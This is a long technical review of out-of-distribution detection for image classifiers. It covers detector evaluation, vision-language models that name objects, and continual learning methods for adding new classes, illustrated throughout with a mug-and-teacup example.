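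Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which changes the logits as well as lowering accuracy, so the rise may be due more to that method than to accuracy itself. The fall is very small. Among well-trained ResNet-50s, accuracy therefore seems almost useless for predicting detection performance. This undermines the advice to train for accuracy and expect better detection, though it does not contradict Vaze and colleagues' finding across different designs.

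Any link between a classifier's accuracy and its detector's performance arises partly because a more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer known objects, which leaves its detector fewer hard pictures to rank. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested 20 detectors on 396 small classifiers, many trained with partly wrong labels. Most of the detectors confused misclassified known objects with unseen objects.

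This effect can be large. Krumpl and colleagues found that the top softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.907 when the familiar pictures were ones the network had labelled correctly, and 0.677 when they were ones it had mislabelled. The overall AUROC is the average of these two, weighted by accuracy, so it would be 0.815 at 60% accuracy (0.6 × 0.907 + 0.4 × 0.677) and 0.861 at 80%. Detection would appear to improve by almost five points even though the network had become no better at separating either group from unseen objects.

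The effect varies between detectors. GRAM, which compares how features vary together in several layers of the network, scored 0.897 on both groups. The better behaviour depends on the system's purpose. A system that withholds doubtful labels benefits when its detector flags mislabelled mugs. When Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors flagged every wrong label, the top softmax probability beat all eight other detectors. A system that collects examples of new classes works better when its detector does not flag those mugs.

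Which detector works best also depends on how the network was trained. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector did alone. ASH, ReAct and the related method SCALE were at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, which suggests that their designers tuned them to it. Newer training methods that blend pictures compress the features and narrow the range of top logits, which removes some of the patterns these detectors rely on.

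In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) try to predict which detectors will suit a trained network. They use eight measurements of the network, such as how tightly each class's features cluster, to produce a shortlist without any unfamiliar pictures. They fitted the method on networks of one design and applied it to another. Compared with always using the single detector that was strongest overall, the shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the best detector in each case by 55–80%. This figure assumes the best choice from each shortlist, which a developer still has to identify.

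### The claim that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better pairings and better formulas cannot solve the main problem. Scores based on outputs measure whether the network is unsure which known label fits, and scores based on features measure whether a picture lies far from the training pictures. An object can belong to a new class even when the network is confident in a known label and the picture lies close to the training pictures.

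In their simplest example, the experiment described earlier, a distance score did barely better than guessing at separating dogs from the known classes, although the network labelled 95% of its airplanes, cats and trucks correctly. Scores based on outputs can fail in the same way. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

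The errors were also common with larger networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The top softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Energy, the top logit and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels) each averaged more than 60%.

Classifiers tend to be uncertain about ImageNet photographs that show several known objects, since more than one label fits. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the familiar pictures, output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of around 0.6.

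They then asked how well any detector could do with a given network's features. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the features of ImageNet pictures from those of an unseen dataset, and tested it on new pictures from both. The largest network was a version of DINOv2, which had learned from a huge collection of unlabelled web pictures. Even with this network's features, the probe misranked more than 5% of pairs containing one picture from ImageNet and one from ImageNet-OOD.

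Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call this error irreducible. The probe could only draw a straight boundary, and a more flexible detector might make fewer errors with the same features. But the probe trained on examples of the classes it had to flag, which no deployed detector gets, and on every network it did better than the best of six ordinary detectors.

Much of the gap came from features irrelevant to the particular novelty. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the researchers could find those combinations only by using the unseen pictures.

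### Sample outliers, an "unknown" class and generative models

If a classifier's training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, a developer could add that requirement by training it on sample outliers. Li and colleagues used this method, called outlier exposure, to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample outliers.

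The training also lowered the network's accuracy on known objects in other datasets and in damaged pictures by more than ten points. A developer who used this method to reject teacups could therefore get a classifier that mislabels more cartoon mugs.

Adding an "unknown" label had similar limits. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network handled bottles and cans well because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the unknown class.

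Ensembles and similar methods detect new classes by measuring disagreement among plausible networks. With more training data, fewer networks remain plausible, and they agree more. Li and colleagues trained a simple version to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting new classes as they added training pictures. With unlimited data the disagreement would vanish, so it could no longer reveal new classes.

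Generative models estimate how common a picture is among the familiar ones, but a more accurate model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Familiar pictures follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar pictures assigns the highest likelihood to 0 and flags values far from it in either direction. Its AUROC is 0.855. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, assigns lower likelihood to higher values. This is the best possible ranking here, and the AUROC approaches 0.921.

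Something similar happened when the researchers modelled real features, those a ResNet-50 produces for ImageNet, with one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution per class. Each time they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. They also tried a diffusion model (the type behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because it could often reconstruct those patterns accurately without having trained on them.

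### The case for imperfect scores

A score that doesn't measure novelty directly can still be useful if novelty usually affects it. On ImageNet's far classes, VarRatio has an AUROC of 0.94 without using any unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues' clearest failures also come from networks with two or three classes. A network that only separates cats from airplanes and trucks can ignore most of a cat's features, but one that distinguishes 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, has to learn much finer detail.

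Broader training gives a further gain. Across 54 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found that the top softmax probability was generally better at detecting new classes when the model was more accurate. Among models that were at least about 75% accurate, the results varied more and depended strongly on the pictures used for pretraining. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the top softmax probability accepted 77% of pictures of unseen classes with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2. Using the top logit instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%.

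The largest jump came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-OOD takes its classes from that collection. Those models had already trained on labelled images of the supposedly unseen classes before retraining on the usual 1,000 classes.

Pretraining on classes missing from the developer's list would be an advantage in many applications. A model that learned about teacups in pretraining has features that separate them from mugs, even if the list has no teacup label. This helps with common objects, but not with a newly invented product or an undiscovered species. A test made of web pictures is likely to overstate how well a heavily pretrained model would detect such new classes.

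Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally helps, so the disagreement is about how much help to expect. Their experiments are good evidence that no detector of this type is dependable for every new class, but weaker evidence that developers should abandon such detectors, since they offer no working replacement. They recommend estimating the probability that a picture comes from a different distribution, which requires an assumption about what the new pictures will be like.

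### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

Some researchers make that assumption by fitting a detector to examples of unfamiliar pictures. They usually fit it on half of a dataset and test it on the other half. This prevents the detector from memorising individual pictures, but it can still learn what is typical of that dataset.

In Lee and Kang's comparison of linear detectors, described earlier, fitting the detectors only on other datasets lowered the average AUROC by about 7 points on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-100. The change was larger at the usual threshold, where the share of unseen pictures accepted rose from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100.

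The main cause was that the detectors could use *which* known class a picture resembled. Suppose a detector receives a picture's distances from the mug, bowl and teapot classes, in that order, and all the sample outliers are teacups. It can learn to flag pictures slightly off the centre of the mug class, which works on other teacups but not on a measuring jug that lies near the bowls. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest removes the information about which class is closest, so the detector has to rely on a more general pattern, such as being moderately close to one class and far from the rest.

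Lee and Kang ran this comparison with all the known classes. On ImageNet, the usual test overstated the AUROC by 8.3 points with unsorted distances and 3.1 points with sorted ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 16.8 and 6.8. Both versions used the same distances and fitting method. The number of adjustable constants mattered much less; in a separate test, raising it from 13 to about 540,000 increased the overstatement by only 1.6 points.

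For linear detectors they also derived a formula. The difference between the average features of an unfamiliar dataset and those of the known pictures can be drawn as an arrow, scaled by how much the features normally vary. Let L be the length of the test dataset's arrow, and θ the angle between it and the average arrow of the datasets used for fitting. Then

loss of separation = L × (1 − cos θ)

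where separation is the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, in standard deviations. With L = 2, the loss is 0.2 if cos θ is 0.9 and 1.2 if it is 0.4. Those are close to the average cosines that Lee and Kang measured, which were 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that expose it. The formula's predictions ranked the actual losses on ImageNet almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

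A developer can reduce the overstatement by fitting on more kinds of unfamiliar picture. It shrank each time Lee and Kang added a dataset, including the last. Their largest collections had only four other datasets for ImageNet and five for CIFAR-100, so a much broader collection might reduce it considerably further.

### The cost of a 60% false positive rate

Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures, of which 200 show objects from new classes. Suppose also that its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, about the best average in the table above for ImageNet's near classes.

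| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pictures of new classes | 80 | 120 |
| 9,800 pictures of known classes | 490 | 9,310 |

The detector catches 80 of the new objects and misses 120, which then get wrong labels. It also raises 490 false alarms, so only about one flagged picture in seven shows a new class. If the detector had an FPR@95 of 29%, which is VarRatio's result on far classes, it would miss about 58 new objects and raise the same 490 false alarms. Lee and Kang's fitted ImageNet detector would appear to miss 10 of the 200 new objects in the usual test, but it would miss about 71 if they came from a dataset it had not been fitted on.

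When new objects are rarer, a smaller share of the flagged pictures show one. With 20 among the 10,000, the same detector catches 8 and raises 499 false alarms, so about one flagged picture in 63 shows a new object. Its AUROC and FPR@95 are unchanged, because neither depends on how common new objects are. Ahmed and Courville therefore prefer average precision, which is based on the share of flagged pictures that show new objects and falls as those objects become rarer.

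Some of the 490 false alarms prevent errors, because they withhold labels from known objects that the classifier would have mislabelled. This is especially likely if the detector uses the top softmax probability.

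## Tests of models that match pictures to written labels

With CLIP, a developer who finds teacups among the mugs can add the word "teacup" to the list of labels. Multimodal language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in words, don't need a list. For everyday objects, a model that has learned enough words partly solves the problem of unseen classes. But somebody still has to supply the right words to CLIP, and models that answer without a list make other kinds of errors.

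### When the right word is missing

For each label i, CLIP calculates a similarity sᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the picture's list of numbers and the label's. CLIP then multiplies each similarity by a constant, τ, and applies softmax to the results (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*).

Suppose τ is 100 and a photo of a teacup has similarities of 0.27 to "mug", 0.22 to "bowl" and 0.23 to "teapot". The probability of "mug" is then 0.98. If the developer adds the label "teacup", with a similarity of 0.30, its probability is 0.95 and that of "mug" falls to 0.05. Without that label, CLIP is as confident in the wrong answer as an ordinary classifier.

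Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues measured this failure on ImageNet in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024). They showed each of the 50,000 validation pictures to CLIP and five similar models twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the picture's own label removed. They counted every answer in the second round as an error, then tried to use the models' confidence to separate these errors from the correct answers in the first round.

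With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, depending on the model, so the models accepted about 53% to 69% of the pictures whose label was missing. Ordinary detectors did about as badly on ImageNet's near classes.

The test counts some acceptable answers as errors because ImageNet's labels overlap, for example when the label "coffee mug" is missing and the model answers "cup". But the test is lenient in its choice of familiar pictures, since it includes only those that the model labelled correctly, which are the easiest to tell from unseen classes.

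Listing every noun in the dictionary as a label could make a model less accurate, because each extra word is another possible wrong answer. When Miller and colleagues added WordNet classes related to ImageNet's to the list of labels, the models became less accurate on the original classes and worse at rejecting pictures whose label was missing.

Adding a word for a new class also works less well after prompt tuning, a common way to adapt CLIP to a task. Prompt tuning replaces the fixed phrase "a photo of a" with numbers learned from a few labelled pictures per class. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuned models were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on classes added afterwards. If a developer tunes CLIP on mugs, bowls and teapots and later adds "teacup", the model may choose the right label more often than not, but the probability it gives for "teacup" is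 likely to be too high. The researchers reduced these errors in confidence by keeping the average and spread of the numbers that represent the labels close to those of the original CLIP during tuning.

### Detectors that use words

Maximum concept matching, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores an image by the highest softmax probability among the written labels. It usually sets τ to 1, which keeps the probabilities close together. With this setting, the teacup above scores 0.343 when "teacup" is missing from the list. A cartoon mug with similarities of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.21 scores 0.340. The detector therefore ranks the cartoon as less familiar than the teacup, the same mistake an ordinary classifier makes.

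Other detectors add words that are not valid answers, called negative labels, and flag a picture that matches them too well. Miller and colleagues tried random strings such as "braxl". Without these strings, the ImageBind model chose a wrong ImageNet label for all 50,000 pictures whose own label was missing. Adding 2,500 strings reduced that number to 22,872. However, the model's accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because pictures of listed objects also matched the random strings.

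Real words work better as negative labels. NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds about 10,000 of them, and *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the same 10,000. The detector adds up exp(τsᵢ) over the known labels and divides by the total over all labels. If "teacup" is one of the negative labels, the known labels' share for the teacup is 0.05, and the detector flags it. If the closest negative label is "saucer", with a similarity of 0.25, the share is 0.88, and the detector treats the teacup as familiar. NegLabel picks words far in meaning from the known labels, so for a classifier of mugs it would probably leave out "teacup".

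Most published results are for far classes. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures from May 2026 for a large CLIP model whose known classes are ImageNet's 1,000. At the usual threshold, NegLabel wrongly accepted as known 1% of iNaturalist's pictures of wild species, 22% and 32% of pictures from two collections of scenes, and 40% of pictures of textures. The paper's own choice of negative labels lowered the average from 23.8% to 21.6%. The iNaturalist figure is probably so low because the negative labels include many names of living things, whereas few nouns describe a texture.

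For near classes, a multimodal language model can suggest what the known objects might be confused with. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, choose one typical picture of each known class and ask the model for categories that look similar. For "husky dog", the examples in their prompt are "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda". CLIP then compares each new picture with both the known labels and the suggestions, and the score is

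highest probability of a known label − 0.25 × highest probability of a suggested label

If the probabilities are 0.05 for "mug" and 0.95 for the suggested label "teacup", the score is −0.19 and the detector flags the picture. But the prompt specifies categories outside the known object's "primary group", so a model that follows it literally would never suggest "teacup" for "mug".

In January 2026, Xu and colleagues reported near-OOD results on two small subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 20 similar classes. The table shows each detector's FPR@95, the share of pictures from unseen classes that it accepted.

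| Detector | 10 classes known, 20 unseen | 20 classes known, 10 unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Suggestions from class names alone | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Suggestions from names and pictures | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| True names of the unseen classes | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the much worse 60% or more for ordinary detectors on ImageNet's near classes, because a picture is much less likely to resemble one of 10 or 20 known classes than one of 1,000. When Xu and colleagues used all 1,000 classes, their detector accepted an average of 57% to 60% of pictures from unseen classes, even though those classes were far ones. For that test they used a different prompt, meant for far classes, and a smaller CLIP model than the one used for the NegLabel results.

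Detection was almost perfect once the list contained the unseen classes' names (last row of the table). CLIP's features therefore did separate those classes, but the detector had lacked the right words for them.

### Whether the classes were unseen

These tests may not measure how well a model recognizes classes it has never seen. ImageNet's everyday objects are common on the web, so the "unseen" classes were almost certainly in CLIP's training data and missing only from the list of labels. OpenAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check this for each class.

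Miller and colleagues accept this and define an unknown object as one missing from the list, whatever the model learned in training. Their definition suits cases where a developer forgot to put teacups on the list. But a good score under it is weak evidence that the model can handle objects that are new to it, whose names a language model could not suggest. Testing this ability would require pictures of things that first appeared after the model's training ended.

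### Letting the model choose the name

In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) tested 13 multimodal models without giving them a list of labels to choose from. They asked the models "What type of object is in this image?" about pictures from ten datasets, which ranged from everyday objects to specific car and aircraft models.

Free answers are hard to mark, because "sofa" is a correct answer for a picture labelled "couch". Conti and colleagues used four measures:

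- Text inclusion checks whether the official label appears word for word in the answer.
- Llama inclusion asks a language model, Llama, whether the answer fits the label.
- Semantic similarity turns the answer and the label into lists of numbers and compares them.
- Concept similarity does the same for each phrase of the answer and keeps the best match.

The choice of measure can greatly change a model's score. On the car and aircraft datasets, the model LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.0% by text inclusion and 76.7% by Llama inclusion. It almost never named the exact car or aircraft model, but Llama often counted a general answer such as "car" as correct. The similarity measures can score a wrong answer above a correct one. For a photograph of a caprese salad, "creamy sauce" scored higher than "food", although only "food" is correct.

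The best model was right on 79% of pictures of everyday objects and scenes by Llama inclusion, and on 46% by text inclusion. Models gave exact names even less often on fine-grained datasets, such as datasets of birds, dogs and aircraft. In *Fine-R1* (2026), seven general multimodal models averaged between 8% and 14% by text inclusion.

In many of the errors, the model named an object that was in the picture, but not the one the dataset's makers had labeled. Conti and colleagues used another program to list everything visible in each picture, and found that between 30% and 60% of the plainly wrong answers matched something on its list.

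### Too general, or wrong

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) counted how often Qwen2.5-VL, a model with seven billion weights, gave answers that were correct but too general. They tested it on fine-grained pictures of flowers, food and pets, and very fine-grained pictures of cars and aircraft. A large language model compared each answer with the official label. For a golden-winged warbler, "warbler" would be slightly too general and "bird" much too general.

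| Answer | Fine-grained, before training | Fine-grained, after | Very fine-grained, before | Very fine-grained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specific as the label, or more so | 39.5% | 69.0% | 4.0% | 26.2% |
| Slightly too general | 4.3% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 54.2% |
| Much too general | 39.4% | 10.7% | 74.5% | 5.1% |
| No answer | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 15.2% | 8.1% | 14.5% |

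Before the extra training, answers that were much too general were more than twice as common as wrong ones on flowers, food and pets, and nine times as common on cars and aircraft. A general name is a far safer error than a neighbouring category, and tagging a teacup "cup" misleads nobody. A general name can still omit important information, as when an app tags a death cap "mushroom" without identifying it as poisonous.

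The "wrong" row combines answers that name a neighbouring category, such as "pomeranian" for a pug, with plain mistakes, such as "sofa" for a dalmatian. Conti and colleagues separated the two by how similar the answer was to the label, but they chose the cut-off arbitrarily, so there is no reliable figure for either kind of error.

### Why the models lagged, and what training changed

In 2024, Yuhui Zhang and colleagues found that multimodal language models were far less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet, even when choosing from a list of class names. They linked a model's accuracy on a class to how often that class appeared in its training data. Many of these models use an image encoder from CLIP or a similar model, so they often had the visual information but had not learned to connect it with the right name.

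Angheben and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-VL had already learned the specific names by asking it about each picture 64 times and keeping the best answer. The share of specific answers on flowers, food and pets rose from 39.5% to 74.2%, and wrong answers almost disappeared. They conclude that the model had learned the names but failed to produce them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone guessing at random among 20 dog breeds has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 tries.

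Their training experiment is more convincing. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. The model gave ten answers for each training picture, and an answer earned a reward only if it was correct and none of the other correct answers was more specific. For a picture of a golden-winged warbler, "warbler" could earn a reward if none of the ten answers was "golden-winged warbler". Rewarding only exact answers encouraged guessing and raised the share of wrong answers on flowers, food and pets from 15.4% to 21.5%.

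After training on 3,000 photographs of birds, the model also gave more specific answers about pets, food, cars and aircraft. It can't have learned the names of cars from bird photographs, so it must have learned many of them earlier. However, the share of wrong answers on cars and aircraft rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

Simpler changes had mixed effects. Conti and colleagues found that adding "Be specific" to the question increased errors, but naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5% of the general answers into specific ones. Showing a model labelled examples can also help, but *Large Multimodal Models as General In Context Classifiers* (2026) reports that models struggle when the examples are imperfect.

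### Forcing free answers back onto a list

Many systems need one label from a fixed list, for instance to file a picture in a database. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* tested whether models can do this by giving them all 1,000 ImageNet labels and telling them to pick one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave an answer that was not on the list for 5.3% of pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8%. For a photograph of a bird that the annotators judged to be an albatross, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class.

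An answer outside the list could warn that the object is not on the list. Such answers were more common for pictures that showed no listed object, at 16.4% for GPT-4o and 42.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. This is a poor way to detect unlisted objects, because GPT-4o still chose a listed label for more than four in five of those pictures.

The researchers replaced each answer that was not on the list of labels with the listed label closest to it in meaning. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%, because many of its answers were different names for listed classes. But the method can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, such as changing "teacup" back to "mug".

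A model's accuracy also depends on how many labels it has to choose from. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o picked the official label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random, 90.7% when they were easily confused with it, and 74.7% when it had all 1,000 labels to choose from. A multiple-choice score can therefore greatly overstate how well a model names objects. With corrected labels and the full set of pictures, GPT-4o reached 82.4%, compared with 90.0% for EVA-02, the best ordinary classifier in the study.

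### Visual reliability in late 2026

The models in these naming tests are one or more generations old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models in November 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people. The test is much broader than classification and includes arithmetic, logic and word puzzles. Its picture questions are more about counts, colours, positions and written text than about the names of objects. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

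The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this measure.

A model that is right 99% of the time, with errors falling at random, would give 16 correct answers in a row in only 85% of groups. But chance explains only part of the drop, since roughly half of it across the 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries.

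Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common were misjudged positions or directions (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Another AI model sorted the errors, and when a second one repeated the sorting, the share for perception was almost the same. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. On the strict measure, it raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

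Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. As with ImageNet-A, the selection favours weaknesses that models share. The results also don't measure how often a current model would call a teacup a mug. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about relying on a single answer from such a model, even for a question as simple as which mug is in front.

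## Experiments on teaching a classifier new classes

Adding the word "teacup" to CLIP's list of labels takes seconds, but a classifier that learned its labels in training needs more training to learn another. Suppose a shop uses the classifier of mugs, bowls and teapots. Its detector flags some pictures as unfamiliar, and an employee labels the 500 that show teacups. The developer then adds a fourth output to the network, with its own weights, and has to train the network to choose it for teacups.

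The safest method is to train a new network on all the old pictures and the teacups. But the developer may no longer have the old pictures, or may not be able to afford a full training run for every new class. Researchers in continual learning look for cheaper ways to update a network, and usually judge them by how close the results come to those of full retraining.

### How training on teacups damages knowledge of mugs

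One shortcut is to continue training the old network on the teacups alone. For simplicity, suppose this changes only the last layer's weights. The teacup starts with logits of 4.0 for "mug", 1.0 for "bowl", 0.5 for "teapot" and 0 for the new label, so the network assigns "mug" a probability of 0.91. Each training step raises its logit for "teacup" and lowers its logit for "mug".

A photographed mug has features similar to the teacup's, and its logits are weighted sums of those features, so they move in the same directions as the teacup's logits. With the invented features used earlier, (2.6, 0.4) for the teacup and (3.1, −0.2) for the mug, six steps of size 0.1 lower the mug's logit for "mug" from 6.0 to 3.2 and raise its logit for "teacup" from 0 to 3.5. The network now labels the mug "teacup", and training doesn't correct this error because the training set contains no mugs.

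A network trained on new classes can forget the old ones, a problem researchers have known about since the late 1980s and call catastrophic forgetting. In a real network, this training changes the earlier layers as well as the last one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on a new task changes weights that mattered for the old one. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten batches of ten, without any protection against forgetting. At the end, the network gave every test picture a label from the last batch.

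### Three kinds of incremental learning

How much forgetting matters depends on what the network has to do afterwards. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three cases. Suppose the shop's network learns mugs, bowls and teapots in one stage, and teacups and saucers in the next.

- In **task-incremental learning**, the network is told which stage each test picture belongs to. It has to tell a teacup from a saucer, but never a teacup from a mug.
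- In **domain-incremental learning**, the labels stay the same and the pictures change. The network might learn mugs, bowls and teapots from photographs and later from cartoons, and then has to label both without being told which is which.
- In **class-incremental learning**, the network has to choose among all five classes without being told the stage. This is the shop's problem.

Results from one kind of experiment are weak evidence about the others, because a classifier can still distinguish the classes it learned within each stage but confuse classes from different stages, such as mugs and teacups.

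### Replaying stored pictures

Replay means keeping some of the old pictures and mixing them with the new ones during training. The mugs in the mixture then push back when training on teacups lowers their scores. Rebuffi and colleagues' method, iCaRL, is an influential version. It works as follows:

1. The developer sets a limit on stored pictures, such as 2,000, and divides it equally among the classes. With three classes each gets about 667 places, and with four each gets 500.
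2. Before training on new classes, the program records the old network's outputs for every training picture.
3. It trains the network on the new pictures and the stored ones. For the new classes, the target is the correct label. For the old classes, the target is the recorded output.
4. It chooses which new pictures to store, one at a time. Each choice brings the average features of the chosen pictures as close as possible to the average for the whole class. When a class later loses places, the program drops the most recent choices first, so the remaining ones still represent the class well.
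5. To classify a picture, it averages the features of each class's stored pictures and picks the class with the nearest average.

Ordinary output weights may no longer fit the features if training changes them. The last step avoids this problem because the program can recompute the averages from the stored pictures.

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested what each part of iCaRL contributes. On CIFAR-100, with classes added ten at a time, iCaRL's accuracy averaged 64.1% over the stages. It fell to 59.3% when the network's own outputs were used to classify pictures instead of the nearest average, and to 59.9% when the recorded outputs weren't used as training targets. A version with recorded outputs but no stored pictures scored 44.4%. With classes added two at a time, that version scored only 11.7% while iCaRL scored 57.0%, so the stored pictures contributed the most.

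### Protecting important weights

Storing pictures may be impossible, for instance when they are private. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, stores information about the weights instead. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

loss on B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect task A. Fᵢ measures how much the weight mattered for task A, based on how sensitive the network's probabilities on that task are to small changes in the weight.

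Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have F values of 10 and 0.1. Moving each weight 0.5 away from its old value adds 1.25 to the loss for the first and 0.0125 for the second, so training mostly changes the second.

The method worked well in tests on handwritten digits. Each new task used the same ten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new way, and the network learned several such tasks while losing little accuracy on the earlier ones. But the tests did not cover learning new classes, because the labels were the same in every task.

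### Copying the old network's answers

Another method, Learning without Forgetting, preserves the network's outputs instead of its weights. The developer keeps a copy of the old network, shows it the new teacup pictures and records its probabilities for the old labels. The developer then trains the new network to learn the label "teacup" while keeping its probabilities for the old labels close to the recorded ones. Researchers call this distillation, and iCaRL uses it too.

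Van de Ven and colleagues first divide the logits by 2, which gives the smaller probabilities more weight. For the teacup, the old network's probabilities for mug, bowl and teapot change from 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.72, 0.16 and 0.12. None of the three classes is correct, but the probabilities reflect something about how the old network separates them. The method has no pictures of mugs, so it preserves only as much of this knowledge as the old network's outputs for teacups reveal.

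### Accuracy under one protocol

van de Ven and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-100 divided into ten stages of ten classes. All the methods used similar small networks, whose early layers had been trained on CIFAR-10 and then fixed. Replay and iCaRL could store 100 of the 500 training pictures per class. The table shows accuracy after the last stage.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
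|---|---|---|---|
| Training on each stage in turn | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| iCaRL | Not tested | Not tested | 37.8% |
| A separate model of each class | Not tested | Not tested | 46.8% |
| Training on all stages together | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

EWC nearly matched full training when the network was told the stage, but it scored only 8.2% when learning new classes, below the 10% maximum for a network that answers only with the last ten classes. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that EWC preserves the distinctions learned within each stage but never teaches the network to compare classes from different stages. For example, if the network learns mugs and bowls in one stage and teacups in another, protecting the weights that separate mugs from bowls doesn't teach it to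 separate mugs from teacups.

Even the good task-incremental scores are less impressive than they look. Training a separate, smaller network for each stage, which involves no forgetting, scored 76.8%, slightly more than EWC or replay.

The best incremental method trained a small generative model of each class's features, using only that class's pictures. A new picture gets the label of the model that assigns it the highest likelihood. The models share no adjustable weights, so learning teacups can't damage the model of mugs. The method's accuracy came within three points of full training, though full training reached only about 50% with these small networks.

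### Frozen features from a large network

A pretrained network makes this separation easier, because its features may already distinguish teacups from mugs. The developer can freeze the network and add each new class by averaging the features of its images, as with the Mahalanobis distance. The mean for mugs doesn't depend on when teacups are added. In *LoRanPAC* (2024), this method, called SimpleCIL, scored 80.5% on CIFAR-100 however many classes were added per stage.

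Since class means can't improve poor features, other methods add small trainable parts to the frozen network. *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* (2026) describes several that use prompts, short lists of learned numbers fed into the network along with the picture. L2P keeps a pool of prompts, while CODA-Prompt combines learned pieces into a different prompt for each picture. *Miles* (2026) uses adapters, small extra layers that adjust the features. It adds a new set for each stage and trains it to pull pictures towards the mean of their own class and away from the class means of other stages.

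*Miles* also compares 18 methods that start from the same network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Full retraining reaches 92.9% on CIFAR-100, and the paper reports how far below that each method finishes. Subtracting each gap from 92.9% gives these final accuracies for 100 classes learned in 10 or 50 stages.

| Method | 10 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Training all weights on each stage in turn | 70.4% | 29.2% |
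| Replay, 20 pictures per class | 77.8% | 68.0% |
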